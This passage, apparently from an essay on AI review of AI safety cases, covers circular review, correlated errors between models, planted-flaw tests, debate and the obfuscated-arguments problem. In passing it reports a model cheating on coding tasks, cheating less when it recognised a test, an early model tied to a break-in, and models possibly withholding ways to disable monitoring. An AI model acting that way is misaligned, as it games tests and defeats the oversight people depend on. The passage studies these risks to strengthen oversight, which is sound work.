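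For "candid and largely faithful" to count as evidence, several things must be true:

- Mythos 5 was willing to report whatever it found, even if that made Claude models look dangerous.
- If it was unwilling, it couldn't have slanted the review without somebody noticing.
- It opened the records that mattered, in 24 minutes.
- Those records were accurate, including any that Claude models had produced.

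The first item would probably fail if claim 3 or claim 4 were false, since both concern severe misalignment that nobody knows about. The second item is an instance of claim 1, that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Claude's favourable verdict on these three claims is therefore circular and should count as almost no evidence for them. As Mowshowitz notes, Anthropic accepts that many of its other claims would fail if the models did have strong covert capabilities.

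Anthropic had asked the narrower question of whether the draft matched the company's records, and Claude may well have answered it correctly. But a model with something to hide would also have a motive to call a reassuring report faithful, so asking the narrower question doesn't remove the problem.

The three criticisms are worth much more. Staff could check the records to see whether the data mechanism had failed, and Anthropic agreed that Claude's point was fair. Outsiders can't see the records, but a company has little reason to concede points against its own report unless they are true. The leaked evaluations also matter to the argument, because part of claim 3 relies on the alignment assessment, and a model trained on the test material might pass without being aligned.

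The criticisms are good evidence that the process can bring up awkward facts. They don't prove that Claude is honest or justify trusting the rest of the verdict, because a dishonest reviewer might also make a few true complaints to seem credible.

In its review, Claude could compare the report with internal records, but it was not independent. METR's reviewers, Jurkovic and colleagues, were far more independent, but they worked only from the report, so they had to assume that Anthropic had described its evidence accurately. If a reader cites Claude's review to justify that assumption, METR's conclusion then depends on Claude too.

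### How similar are different models' mistakes?

Using a model from another company as the reviewer makes AI review less circular only if the two models make different mistakes. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel and colleagues, 2025) measured how much models' answers agree beyond what their accuracy alone would produce, and found that more capable models were more similar. Harder questions explained little of this trend, and changing the models' internal design may not be enough to reverse it. Goel and colleagues worry that as models' remaining flaws become harder to see, people will rely more on AI oversight while the overseers' mistakes become more alike.

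*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that errors match more closely among more accurate models and among models that share a developer or base architecture. A relative of the model under review is therefore a particularly poor reviewer. A model from another developer should be better, but the finding about accuracy suggests that this advantage is shrinking as models improve.

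The size of the effect depends heavily on the task. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026), pairs drawn from 15 open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) judged whether the same claims were true. On average, 13.3% of the false claims were accepted by both models, and the correlation between their errors was 0.25. If both models in a pair erred equally often, each accepted roughly 29% of the false claims, and both would have accepted about 8% if their errors had been independent. Correlation therefore raised the share of false claims that both accepted by more than half, but the second model still caught many of the first one's mistakes.

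The researchers also tried probes, which are small programs that judge a claim from a model's internal activity instead of its written answer. Probes reduced the share of false claims that got past both overseers to 9.1% because they were more accurate. They were no more independent, since their errors were at least as correlated as those in the written answers.

Errors seem to be much more strongly correlated in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions that had since been resolved, and found error correlations between 0.74 and 0.82. These figures probably overstate the shared bias, because if three sensible forecasters each give a 30% chance to an event that then happens, all three miss by 70 points in the same direction. Human experts would show some of the same correlation. The judgements about fixed claims are a better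 guide to reviewing, because a flaw is either in the document or not.

Models also tend to favour work like their own. Epoch AI, a research group, reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) that recent models preferred their own output to better human work. This bias matters most when AI wrote the safety case, and it could also skew a comparison between a developer's AI-written argument and a critic's human-written one. A model may be more lenient still when the conversation shows that it wrote the text, so the reviewing model should at least start in a new session that doesn't include the drafting.

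### Rival models and older models

Using another developer's model as the reviewer guards against bad motives better than against honest mistakes. If Mythos 5 wanted to protect Claude models, a GPT model would have no obvious reason to help, but both might overlook the same ambiguous word. It is also awkward to give a rival's model access to confidential internal records. Running an open-weight model on the developer's own computers would avoid this, though that model might be less capable.

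Another option is a weaker model that people understand better. Anthropic already does this by having Opus 4.6 and 4.8 monitor newer models. A weaker model is presumably less able to hide bad intentions, and people have had longer to notice any, but it catches fewer flaws.

A weaker model may be worth using even though it catches fewer flaws. Suppose it finds only half of the fatal flaws but honestly reports every one it finds. It then passes 100 flawed cases out of the 1,000, so the chance that a passed case is flawed is about 11%. The chance is 13% with the stronger reviewer, which finds 80% of the flaws but doesn't always report what it finds. Using both reduces the chance to 7%, if the weaker model is as likely to catch the flaws that the stronger one passed as any others.

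These figures depend on the weaker model being honest, and age doesn't guarantee that. Opus 4.6 is one of Anthropic's monitors, and an early version of it was responsible for the January break-in that the company overlooked for months. That incident doesn't show that Opus 4.6 would shield other models, but if something in Anthropic's training makes models untrustworthy, its older models may have the same fault. An older model from a different developer would be a safer choice.

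### Planting flaws for an AI reviewer

Organisers can measure an AI reviewer's detection rate by planting flaws, just as they do with human reviewers. The test exposes blind spots, and nobody has to trust the reviewer because the organisers already know where the flaws are.

Testing is difficult because models can recognise tests. Fortune (2025) reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed signs of this in about 13% of transcripts from an automated assessment, especially when the scenarios were strange. Anthropic took this as an "urgent sign" that the scenarios needed to be more realistic. Mowshowitz describes a more recent experiment in which Anthropic trained a version of Opus 4.8 to cheat on coding tasks. The model cheated significantly less when the task was presented as a test for cheating, and its reasoning often showed that it was holding back because it was being tested for cheating.

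A reviewer that behaves this way could find every planted flaw and still keep quiet about a real one. A good score therefore shows that the model can find such flaws, but is much weaker evidence that it will report them when it thinks the stakes are real. A bad score is more informative, because a reviewer that misses obvious planted flaws shouldn't be doing the job, whatever the reason.

A realistic test is harder for a model to recognise as a test, and organisers can build realistic tests from old mistakes. Anthropic has said that its February risk report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", an omission of the same kind as the training service missing from M's case. An organiser could give a model the February report, along with the records that existed at the time, and see whether it notices the missing platforms. The model must not have learned the answer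 in training, so organisers would need a steady supply of unpublished mistakes. Developers could provide them by keeping the flawed drafts that reviewers have corrected.

Anthropic has run a similar test. It knew of simple ways to disable its internal monitoring and asked Mythos 5, Model 2 (its unreleased internal model) and earlier models to guess the system's most important weaknesses. None of the models mentioned any of these methods. We can't tell from their answers alone whether they didn't know of the methods or knew and didn't say. If they didn't know, that would be reassuring about the monitoring but would count against using the models as reviewers.

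### Setting two models against each other

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes having two models argue for opposite answers while a person decides which one wins. Training rewards the winner, so each model has an incentive to expose the other's mistakes. The judge doesn't have to check the whole argument, because the debaters narrow their disagreement to a single point that a person can assess. Instead of a pass that nobody can check, debate is meant to give the human reviewer specific objections to assess.

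*Debate update* (2020), by Elizabeth Barnes and Paul Christiano, describes a serious weakness of debate called the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater can build an argument so long that it must contain an error, but neither side can find it.

Suppose that a debater claims a certain 600-digit number is prime. The opponent knows that it isn't, because quick tests can show this without revealing a factor. The dishonest debater splits the claim into a million smaller ones, each stating that no factor lies in a particular range. At least one of these is false, but finding out which could take more computing power than anyone has. The opponent can only insist that there is a mistake somewhere, and every individual step looks almost certainly true. (Here the judge could run the quick test too, but most arguments have no such shortcut.)

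Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras replied in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) with different rules. One model, the prover, breaks a claim into sub-claims. The other, the estimator, gives each sub-claim a probability. The prover then chooses one sub-claim and marks its probability as too high or too low. The two models repeat the process on that sub-claim until they reach a question a person can judge.

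The estimator no longer has to find the error. In an argument of 200 steps, it can give each step a 99.5% probability of being sound. If the steps are independent, the probability that all of them are sound is only about 37%. The prover can improve on these estimates only if it can identify where they are wrong, so it gains nothing from hiding an error it can't locate itself. The researchers proved that, under certain assumptions, an honest debater can win with about as much computing power as its opponent.

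One of those assumptions is that the argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities don't change the conclusion much. The 200-step argument is far from stable. If each step were 99.9% likely to be sound instead of 99.5%, the probability that the whole argument is sound would rise from 37% to 82%, and no reviewer can reliably distinguish 99.5% from 99.9%. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover a safety case made up of a long chain of necessary steps. Separate lines of evidence make an argument more stable, which is another reason for developers to provide them.

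Debate is also partly circular. It works only if both models are trying to win, and whether training has made them do so is itself a question about their alignment. Two copies of an untrustworthy model might both avoid a subject on purpose, and two honest models with the same blind spot would avoid it by accident. There also seems to be no published trial of prover-estimator debate on a real safety case. For now, debate is probably most useful for generating objections for people to check.

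### When some dependence is acceptable

It is too much to ask that AI reviewers be completely independent, because human reviewers aren't either. The people who worked on the Nimrod safety case shared the belief that the aircraft was "safe anyway", and some METR employees have close friends at the companies they review. If shared blind spots disqualified AI models, they would disqualify most panels of people too. The models at least work quickly and cheaply. Yu and colleagues considered them effective assistants on assurance cases, though people still had to refine the models' reviews.

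This argument justifies tolerating shared mistakes, but not circular review. If M has dangerous goals, M and its relatives might become worse at reviewing its case. Two engineers with the same training may both miss a flaw in the case, but M's goals don't affect how well they review it. The human equivalent of circular review would be asking an accountant suspected of fraud to audit the accounts, and the blind spots that all accountants share don't justify doing that.

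People can remove much of the circularity by first establishing that a model can't hide its intentions, without relying on that model or its relatives. They can then use the model more freely on the rest of the safety case. In the August risk report, they would need to begin with claims 1, 3 and 4, which take up about 23 pages and amount to seven claims, counting the four sub-claims of claim 3. At 20 hours each, the middle estimate from earlier, checking them would take about 140 hours, or nearly one of the ten person-months for the whole report. Wherever a Claude model graded the underlying test results, people would also have to regrade a sample by hand.
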